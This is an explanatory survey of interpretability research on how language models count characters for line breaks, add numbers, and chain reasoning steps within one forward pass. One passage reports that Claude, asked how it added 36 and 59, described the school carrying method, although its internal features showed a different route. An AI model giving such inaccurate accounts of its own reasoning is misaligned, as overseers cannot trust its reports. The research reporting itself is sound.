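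A curve solves this problem. Suppose the counts lie on a circle, with each character adding an angle $\omega$, and the head rotates the circle by an offset $\epsilon$. The score for count $i$ and width $k$ is then

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \epsilon)\big)$$

which is highest when the space left, $k - i$, equals $\epsilon$. With 2 degrees per character and an offset of 5, a count of 45 scores 1 for a width of 50, and a count of 95 scores 1 for a width of 100. A count of 5 with a width of 50 scores only 0.17. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but its boundary heads perform the same kind of rotation. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices have transformed them, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly above the count.

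This difficulty doesn't arise when Qwen uses a single direction to find the larger of two numbers, because the model compares them with MLP neurons rather than an attention score.

A curve also makes nearby counts easier to tell apart. If 150 points lay on one line, far enough apart to distinguish 41 from 42, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long, and layer normalisation would remove most of the difference in length. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and point in different directions.

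At the other extreme, the model could give every count its own perpendicular direction. That would take 150 dimensions for one quantity, and 42 would be no closer to 43 than to 120, so a slightly wrong estimate would be as bad as a very wrong one. Claude's estimates are noisy, and probes that choose among the 150 counts have a typical error of about 5 characters. Using six dimensions is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar and separates most distant ones. This causes some interference, because counts a certain distance apart become slightly similar again, but the softmax in the boundary heads mostly suppresses these weaker matches.

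### Changing the count and misleading it

Ablating the six dimensions in an early layer greatly increased Claude's loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. This suggests that the model uses these dimensions for line breaking, but not that it uses them as a count. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 in the prompt about aluminum and added the average for another count. They did this at the last two tokens in three early layers. The probability of a line break changed as it would if the line had the new length, and changing only the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect. Substituting a different value for the space left on the line, in the two dimensions that represent it, also changed the prediction.

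Gurnee and colleagues then used what they knew about the heads to build misleading inputs. In a common format for listing code changes, the characters "@@" mark a sensible place to start counting. Some counting heads attend to this marker as well as to line breaks. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and Claude no longer reliably predicted the line break.

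To test whether any odd insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. The line break usually remained the most likely token. A few pairs, mostly from programming languages, sharply lowered its probability from the original 0.79, and these tended to draw the most attention from the counting heads. Inserting characters also distorted Claude's answers when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

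These tests support the roles of the count, the space left and the heads that produce them, but Gurnee and colleagues did not trace the full circuit. They did not work out how Claude combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one limit, which might be the longest line or an average that favours recent ones. They set the MLPs aside when they studied how the count forms, because attention affects the count about four times as much. They also did not study how Claude handles uncertainty in its count, text whose width changes, or next words made of several tokens. Their account of how Claude chooses the next word relies only on features.

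Although the team knew the rule for the task, they made little progress when they first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching. They were looking for quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width, that Claude does not represent separately. They found the right quantities only after examining an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other.

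### Line breaks in open models

For T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters and tested several families of models whose weights are public. The share of line breaks that the models predicted correctly varied widely:

| Models | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | 12–20% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 36% |
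| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 64% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters and larger | 61–68% |
| Gemma 2 | 71–78% |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia model with 410 million parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. The T-Tech researchers suspect that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more.

Models that predicted line breaks well generally also represented position along a curve in their activations. A linear probe accounted for 87% of the variation in position in Gemma 2 9B and 79% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 36% in GPT-2. Features in Llama and Gemma responded to particular ranges of positions, as features in Claude do. But the signal was never strongest in the first two layers, where Claude forms its count, and three dimensions usually captured most of the curve.

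This reproduces the representation but not the mechanism, because the researchers did not intervene on the models. They also used only one line width, 150 characters, so the number of characters so far determines the number remaining, and probing cannot show which of the two a model represents. That could explain why the signal peaked in later layers than it did in Claude, but testing this would require text of several widths.

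### The number of dependent steps in line breaking

For a line break, Claude has to complete about four dependent steps:

1. Heads in the first layer estimate the character count from the lengths of the tokens.
2. Heads in the second layer use this estimate to produce a more accurate one.
3. Boundary heads compare the count with the line width to find the space left. Features for this appear about a third of the way through the model.
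4. Later components compare the space left with the length of the next word. The result is visible at about 90% of the model's depth.

The second step only refines the first, so a rougher version of the procedure would take three steps. Claude can measure earlier lines and choose the next word in parallel with these steps, though choosing the word may take several steps that nobody has traced. The total is close to that of the longest traced chain in the name circuit, which has four steps.

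Claude's attention heads add up many token lengths at once, so a line of 150 characters takes the same number of sequential steps as a line of 15, whereas a person counting one character at a time needs more steps for the longer line. Longer lines do require more heads to cover the range and a finer representation to distinguish the counts.

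## Does a circuit implement one algorithm or many rules of thumb?

Researchers studying addition have found evidence for both answers. Small transformers trained only to add can learn a short trigonometric procedure that works for every input. In language models, one study found thousands of neurons that each implement their own simple rule, while another found signs of a single geometric method.

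### Addition on a circle

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with a modulus of 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon memorised those pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

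By then the model had learned a procedure based on circles. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into a point for the sum. With the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, they use the identities
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
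$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$
3. The output weights compare this point with the point for every possible answer $c$. The result, $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. The logit of $c$ adds up these results over five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Take 5 + 4, which makes 9, or 2 after removing one 7. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before, so 5 lies at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is where the number 2 lies. The possible answers then get these scores:

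| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone puts the right answer 0.38 ahead of its neighbours. Adding frequency 2, which places those neighbours further away on the circle, increases the lead to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter much more when the modulus is 113, because any single frequency puts the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of the closest wrong one. If the model's five frequencies had equal weight, the lead would be about 2.4.

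Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the model with the formulas. In the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons mostly follow a formula with a single frequency. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits increased the loss significantly, but removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The rest of the logits therefore seems to be noise that slightly harms the predictions.

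The circular procedure formed well before the model became accurate on unseen pairs. It existed alongside the memorised answers for thousands of passes, until weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed them. A single model can therefore contain both a general method and a list of memorised cases.

### A second procedure for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), similar networks solved modular addition perfectly in a different way. Zhong and colleagues call the procedure above the clock. It multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs, which attention makes possible because a head multiplies attention shares by values. When the researchers fixed the attention shares so that they no longer depended on the input, the network learned a procedure they call the pizza:

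1. It places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, as before.
2. It averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre.
3. The MLP works out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values instead of products, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value.

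The score for answer $c$ at frequency $k$ is then approximately

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, which is irrelevant to the sum. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle and the network can't distinguish their sums. With a modulus of 7, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs still give weak signals. Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 make 2, but at frequency 1 the first factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. At frequency 2 it is 0.62 for 5 + 4 and 0.90 for 6 + 3, so the second circle compensates for the first circle's weak signal on 6 + 3.

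The trained network's logits fit this formula. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula for about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 100% with six.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention shares could depend on the input. The networks mostly learned the pizza below a certain level of dependence and the clock above it. Wider networks switched at a higher level, and some may combine the two methods by using different circles for each. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues didn't explain these methods. Correct addition, even on every input, therefore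 doesn't show which algorithm a network uses.

### Thousands of neurons with simple rules

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, which represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token and so can produce the answer in one forward pass.

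A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, are enough to keep faithfulness high.

Many of these neurons respond to a pattern in the inputs or the result. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the logits of results from 150 to 180, another raises those of results ending in 8, and a third raises those of results below 165. Only the logit of 158 is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics because the neurons'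 contributions add up in no particular order.

To see how widely this description applies, the researchers listed types of rule and compared the inputs each rule should cover with the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the overlap exceeded 60%, which classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. However, they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and a 60% overlap allows many exceptions.

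The causal tests support the claim that the rules matter. Accuracy started at 95%. Disabling all the neurons for one type of rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that rule covers, and by less on other prompts. The model still answered many of the covered prompts correctly, partly because other rules support the same answers. In a second test, the researchers used each prompt to predict which neurons should matter, then disabled them. This did far more damage than disabling the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

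Prompts the model answered wrongly had more applicable neurons on average than those it answered correctly, but their neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The strength of each rule therefore matters as well as its presence, and we can't use a list of rules without their strengths to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also analysed. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Instead of starting with neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a formula that describes how the residual stream represents a number. They found that a number $a$ is approximately a combination of nine quantities:

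$$a,\quad \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first quantity grows steadily, while the others repeat with period $T$. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the researchers call this shape a generalised helix. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, and the component with period 2 separates odd and even numbers.

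To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a different sum and replaced the first number's residual stream with the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the original residual stream. Using the nine directions that captured the most variation instead of the helix gave 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so it is unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything.

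GPT-J appears to add with a version of the clock:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the final position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for $a+b$.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ to the inputs of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the model's total. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted values preserved about 75% of performance.

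The evidence is weakest for the second step. The helix for the sum appears after these MLPs, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the multiplications that would turn two rotations into one. Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated them in their small model either. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods the models use together, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum has less influence on the answer.

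### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A third account uses features instead of neurons or circles. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two of its main pathways run in parallel:

- One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
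- The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding such a pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

A third pathway adds an estimate of intermediate precision. Together, the approximate size and the last digit give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify it. The estimate here is 92, which is closer to 95 than to 85. So two simple rules can give the exact answer for every sum if the estimate is always close enough.

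The features that respond to a pair of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, are like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model can't skip them. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Suppose a feature is to detect any sum of 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Adding up the contributions gives

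$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore has to detect particular combinations first and merge them in a later layer.

Interventions mostly confirmed the two pathways. When the researchers reversed the activation of the "ends in 6" features, Claude answered 98, as if adding 9 and 9 in the last place while the tens stayed the same. But when they reversed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

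The entries in this addition table also work outside arithmetic problems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the feature for 6 and 9 was active when Claude needed to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A rule that works in both sums and citations is more general than a memory of particular problems.

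When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the method taught at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph for that prompt contained the same features for rough size and last digits as the original graph, so we can't tell from Claude's description which method it used.

### Rules that read a circle

The findings of Nikankin and Kantamneni and their colleagues are more compatible than they first appear. Suppose a neuron reads the circle with period 10 for the sum $s$, and its activation is

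$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}\right) - 0.9\right)$$

For a sum ending in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron is active. For a sum ending in 4 or 6, the cosine is 0.81 and the neuron is silent. The neuron's activations alone would therefore suggest the rule "the sum ends in 5", although its input is a wave. Similarly, a neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 100 can respond to sums between 40 and 60. It would also respond to sums between 140 and 160, unless the linear part of the helix prevented it.

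Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with the bag of heuristics. Their pathway for the last digit also computes the same quantity that a circle with period 10 represents. The three accounts can therefore describe the same computation in terms of its representation, its neurons and its features.

They still disagree about how the model builds its representation of the sum. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right about the multiplications, one formula should describe the neurons in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J for all inputs. If the neurons instead act like separate entries in an addition table, their combined output could still resemble a helix even though the model performs no general rotation, so finding a helix before and after these layers doesn't distinguish the two possibilities.

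The studies also cover different problems. GPT-J represents numbers of 100 and above differently from smaller ones, so a helix fitted to numbers up to 99 can't simply be extended to problems such as 226 − 68. When the task was multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the correct answer's logit by 5.16, less than the 6.65 from generic directions. Nikankin and colleagues included multiplication and division, and call the circular features only part of a larger mechanism.

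Work from 2026 on a related task shows how much the answer can depend on the researcher's choice of description. Networks that learned modular multiplication had seemed to need all frequencies, unlike the few that suffice for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the coordinates that earlier researchers used. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
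|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result, modulus 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 6 by 4 modulo 7, we can write both numbers as powers of 3 and add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so an exponent of 7 is equivalent to an exponent of 1, and the answer is 3. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead of size, the network's embeddings again used only a few frequencies, and its neurons formed clear groups.

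What looks like a large collection of rules can therefore be a short algorithm described in unsuitable coordinates. The same may not be true of arithmetic in Llama or Claude, where no single formula yet accounts for the neurons across all four operators. But failing to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists.

### Explaining a chain of steps

For longer procedures, it matters whether an explanation covers inputs that nobody has examined. The formula for the modulus of 113 also describes the nearly 9,000 pairs that were not in the training data. Among rules of thumb, a rule about last digits applies to numbers of any size, but a rule for results between 150 and 180 does not apply to results near 700. Covering a larger range requires more rules like the second, which researchers have to find and test separately.

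The two-layer transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains show this difference in a controlled setting. Each chain has ten states, so describing one takes 90 independent probabilities. The memorising circuit has to store these for every chain, and it fails on chains outside the training set. The description of the induction circuit stays the same however many chains there are. However, the memorising circuit needs a shorter sequence to predict well, so training doesn't always favour the more general method.

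Even a collection of rules can be manageable in a longer procedure if each step passes on its result in a standard form. For example, a table that maps three numbers from 0 to 99 directly to their sum has a million entries. If the model instead adds two of the numbers first and then adds the third to their sum, two tables with a total of 29,900 entries are enough. The second table doesn't depend on how the model found the first sum.

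Lindsey and colleagues found signs of such reuse when Claude completed "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 normally promote the answer 9. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. This is one example with small numbers, but it suggests that the model can use the same rules for final answers and intermediate steps.

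Small gaps in an explanation become more serious as the number of steps grows. Llama3.1-8B gets 98% of the two-digit additions right. At that accuracy per step, and if errors were independent, it would get a whole chain of 20 additions right only about 67% of the time. To predict which chains fail, we would need to know which additions the model gets wrong, and we can't yet identify those reliably from either the helix or the list of rules.

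## How many dependent steps fit in one pass through a small transformer?

The circuits for names in GPT-2 small and for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku both take about four dependent steps. Neither task has a version that needs six or ten, so neither shows what happens when a task needs more steps than the model's layers can perform. To find out, researchers have trained small transformers on puzzles in which the number of steps varies between prompts.

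In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find paths through trees. The prompt lists the 15 edges of a binary tree with 16 nodes, then gives a goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. It has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The training set contained a tiny fraction of the possible trees, so memorisation can't explain this result.

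### Climbing from the goal

The model searches from the goal, which involves no choices because every node has only one parent. A search from the root would have to explore both branches at a fork, since the right choice may depend on a goal many edges further down. Suppose the edges include 1→5, 1→7, 5→2, 5→8 and 2→9, the root is 1 and the goal is 9.

1. In layer 1, the head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end. The position of "9" in the edge 2→9 now holds both numbers. At the last position in the prompt, the same head fetches the goal, 9.
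2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends in 9 and copies its start, 2.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that ends in 2 and copies 5.
4. In layer 4, the head finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies 1. The search has reached the root, so the next node on the path is 5.

Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for the heads that climb the tree. They are induction heads in reverse, since they match a token and copy its predecessor. Each step up the tree depends on the one before, so a layer can climb only one edge from the goal. The first layer has to prepare the edges, which leaves five layers for climbing.

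To check the first step, the researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream. Before layer 1, a probe at the end of an edge could hardly identify the edge, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.11. After layer 1, the score was 1.00.

The researchers used causal scrubbing to test their account of the climbing. If the account is right, the layer 3 head's output depends only on which node lies two edges above the goal, and the layer 4 head's output only on which node lies three edges above it. So they replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

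### Goals more than five edges away

A path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges, so climbing from the goal doesn't by itself explain the 99.7%. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still behaved as deduction heads, but those in the last two did not. The model has two other mechanisms for these paths.

One way to climb further is to start from several nodes at once. Some positions in the prompt, such as commas or tokens whose content an earlier layer has copied elsewhere, hold no information the model still needs. The model uses these positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, as working memory. At each one, the same deduction heads trace a path up from some node. Suppose the path at the last position runs from 9 to 2 and then to 5, while the path at a comma runs from 5 to 3 and then to 1. Because both paths contain 5, the model can copy the comma's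 path to the last position and climb two more edges at once.

The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the nodes they start from can't depend on the goal. Instead, each position has a default node. For example, position 36 usually starts from node 6, or from another node if 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared. Some of the resulting partial paths will be useless for reaching the goal.

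A probe recovered the expected partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers then replaced the contents of these positions with those from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and hardly any at five, but a large effect beyond that, where the model should begin to need the partial paths. The model still answered correctly on some long paths, so something else must contribute.

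The remaining contribution comes from a rule of thumb in the last two layers, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The heads look at every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they look at lowers the logit of its end and raises the logit of its start. If all these effects have size 1, they add up as follows:

| Node | As the end of an edge | As the start of an edge | Total |
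|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with one child of its own | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Child of the current node, leaf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Node elsewhere, with one child | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Leaf elsewhere | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The rule doesn't use the goal, so it can't choose between the current node's children when both have children of their own. But it works well on long paths. A path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 nodes, leaving only five for side branches, many of which are single leaves. The rule would fail on the last step, because the goal is a leaf, but by then the goal is one edge away and a single climb finds it. In a repeat of the scrubbing test that left intact what the last two heads read from the register tokens and the ends of edges, the model kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths.

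### Where the intermediate results go

After several climbs, the last position holds the goal, its parent, its grandparent and so on, added together in one vector. The next head has to use only the latest of these. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, studied how a transformer keeps the results of successive steps apart. Their prompts contain pairs of tokens, each forming one link of a chain, followed by a starting token. The model has to name the token a fixed number of links further on.

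Their trained model has three layers with one head each, and it follows two links. Let $U_\ell = W_O W_V$ be the product of the output and value matrices in layer $\ell$, and let the links be $a \to b$ and $b \to c$. After layer 1, the position of $b$ in the first pair holds $e_b + U_1 e_a$, and the position of $c$ in the second pair holds $e_c + U_1 e_b$. The next two layers take one link each, after which the last position contains

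$$e_a + U_2 e_b + U_3 e_c$$

along with some leftovers. Each result has passed through a different matrix, which places it in its own part of the residual stream. The researchers call these parts buffers. The head in layer 3 has to compare the $b$ stored with $U_2$ at the last position with the $b$ stored with $U_1$ in the second pair. It can do so if its query and key matrices undo both transformations:

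$$U_2^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, U_1 \approx I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the trained model this product was close to the identity, and during training it approached the identity at the same time as accuracy rose. The condition doesn't refer to any particular token, so the match should also work for unfamiliar ones. The model was right more than 82% of the time when the link before the answer contained a token that had never occurred in training.

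Buffers interfere with each other slightly. If the matrices are random, a match scores about 1 and the interference is of the order of $n/\sqrt{d}$, where $n$ is the number of items stored at each position and $d$ is the width of the residual stream. This model has a width of 400, so the interference is about 0.1 for two items and 0.4 for eight. Longer chains therefore need a wider stream as well as more layers.

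The team also tested the idea by changing how models learn. A three-layer model failed to learn the two-link task from 30,000 examples. Adding a fixed random matrix to each head's matrices, which in effect supplies a ready-made buffer, greatly improved its answers on new examples. Adding an identity matrix instead, which mixes new results with old ones, did not help.

A model of this type with $L$ layers can follow $L-1$ links. An eight-layer model whose weights were set by hand followed seven, which shows that the mechanism can work at that depth, though training might not find it.

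### Doubling the reach with each layer

While the last position follows the first link, other positions can join later links together, as the register tokens do in the tree. In the chain A→B→C→D, for example, the links appear in order in the prompt and A is the starting token. At every layer, each position collects what it can from earlier positions that share a token with it.

| After layer | Position of link A→B | Position of link B→C | Position of link C→D | Last position |
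|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | B, C | C, D | A |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D | A, B |
| 3 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

In layer 3, the last position holds B and attends to a position that has already connected B to D. This adds two links, for a total of three. With a longer chain, a fourth layer adds four more, because other positions have also kept joining links. The total is then seven, and each extra layer roughly doubles it.

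Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, turned this argument into bounds. With $L$ attention layers, the greatest number of links that a transformer can follow in one forward pass lies between

$$2^{L-1} - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}$$

The order of the links in the prompt determines which end of this range applies. A position can read only from earlier positions, so when the links are in order, each can pick up its predecessor but not its successor. If both of a link's neighbours appear before it, its position can pick up both and triple its content.

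| Layers | One link per layer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 5 | 31 | 121 |
| 12 | 11 | 2,047 | 88,573 |

The bounds assume an idealised model in which a position can collect information from every match at once, never loses any of it, and has a residual stream as wide as necessary. The figures in the last row are therefore a poor guide to what a real 12-layer model can do, but they show that depth alone would not prevent it from following very long chains.

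Tian and colleagues trained a three-layer model to compare with the theory. It solved three-link problems perfectly, which is one more link than it could have followed if each layer handled only one. Its accuracy fell to 46.1% on four links and 25.1% on five.

The result for four links is the most informative because the theory predicts which problems the model will get right. For the chain A→B→C→D→E, the position of C→D must collect both its neighbours in layer 2 so that layer 3 can jump from B to E. This is possible only if C→D comes after both B→C and D→E in the prompt. The model answered about 90% of the prompts that meet this condition correctly, and about 20% of the others. If all orders are equally common, a third of the prompts meet the condition, and overall accuracy should be about 43%, close to the measured 46.1%.

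With five links, the last position never receives enough information, whatever the order, so the remaining 25.1% has to come from guessing. All of these figures measure the model's answers rather than its activations, so they support the doubling account only indirectly. But if the model followed one link at a time from the starting token, we wouldn't expect its answers to depend on the position of C→D in this way.

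Earlier theoretical work by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) also relied on doubling. As Tian and colleagues describe it, a transformer with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers can follow $k$ links, so five layers are enough for eight links and eight layers for 100. If a conjecture about parallel computation holds, the number of layers in a transformer of limited size must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$.

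The tree model made only partial use of doubling. With full doubling, six layers could follow 31 links, enough for any path in a 16-node tree, and the rule of thumb about leaves would be unnecessary. Instead, the model learned to climb one edge per layer in several places and combine the results near the end. Its residual stream has only 128 dimensions, which may be too few to store long partial paths at every position, but Brinkmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

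### Two hops, with helpers

Models with spare layers don't necessarily learn to double either. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Musat, Pimentel and colleagues trained two five-layer models, with one head per layer and no MLPs, on two-hop induction. In this task, the model finds an earlier copy of the current token, takes the token after it, and then repeats the process with that token.

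The level of detail is new. The researchers write a head's query and key matrices as a weighted sum of simple operations, such as "attend to the previous position" or "match this token with the one that the first head stored". They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data and the architecture, a model that starts as a sum of these operations remains one throughout training. A five-layer model has 1,428 possible operations. To find the circuit, they discard everything in the trained weights that the operations can't express. Then they remove operations one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal does the least damage, and stop when any further removal would do too much.

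| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the trained model | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| Accuracy with all 1,428 operations | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Operations left in the circuit | 7 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Accuracy with only the four essential operations | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The four essential operations are the ones a textbook solution would need. A head in layer 1 records each token's predecessor, two later heads find one match each, and the output weights read out the result. These heads are in layers 1, 3 and 4 of the first model and layers 1, 2 and 3 of the second, so both models do each hop in a separate layer. The second model matches by token identity throughout, while the first uses positions for one of its matches.

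The other operations are helpers that don't belong to any standard account of induction. According to the main text, they reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. Removing all three helpers from the first model's circuit lowered its score from 0.922 to 0.594. The main text describes the helpers' benefit as marginal, but an appendix describes it as much more than a slight refinement. The second model has one helper, which matters less. Three of the four helpers each share a head with an essential operation, so a search that treats each head as a unit could not distinguish the helper from the essential operation. The fourth, in layer 2 of the first model, has its own head.

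The framework achieves this clarity by giving every combination of heads its own perpendicular part of the residual stream, so the necessary width doubles with each layer. These models have a width of 1,024, or $32 \times 2^5$. At the same rate, 12 layers with one head each would need a width of 131,072, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

A deeper model also took one hop per layer. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 12 layers and one head per layer on chains of up to four hops. In one task, each number in the prompt says how many positions to jump back, and the chain ends at a letter. The model works from the far end of the chain. In the first layer, the position whose number points directly to the letter copies the letter. In the second layer, the position that points to that one copies the letter from it. In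 a four-hop example, the last position already attended to the right place in the second and third layers but received the letter only in the fourth, so the attention pattern alone would have suggested that the letter arrived earlier.

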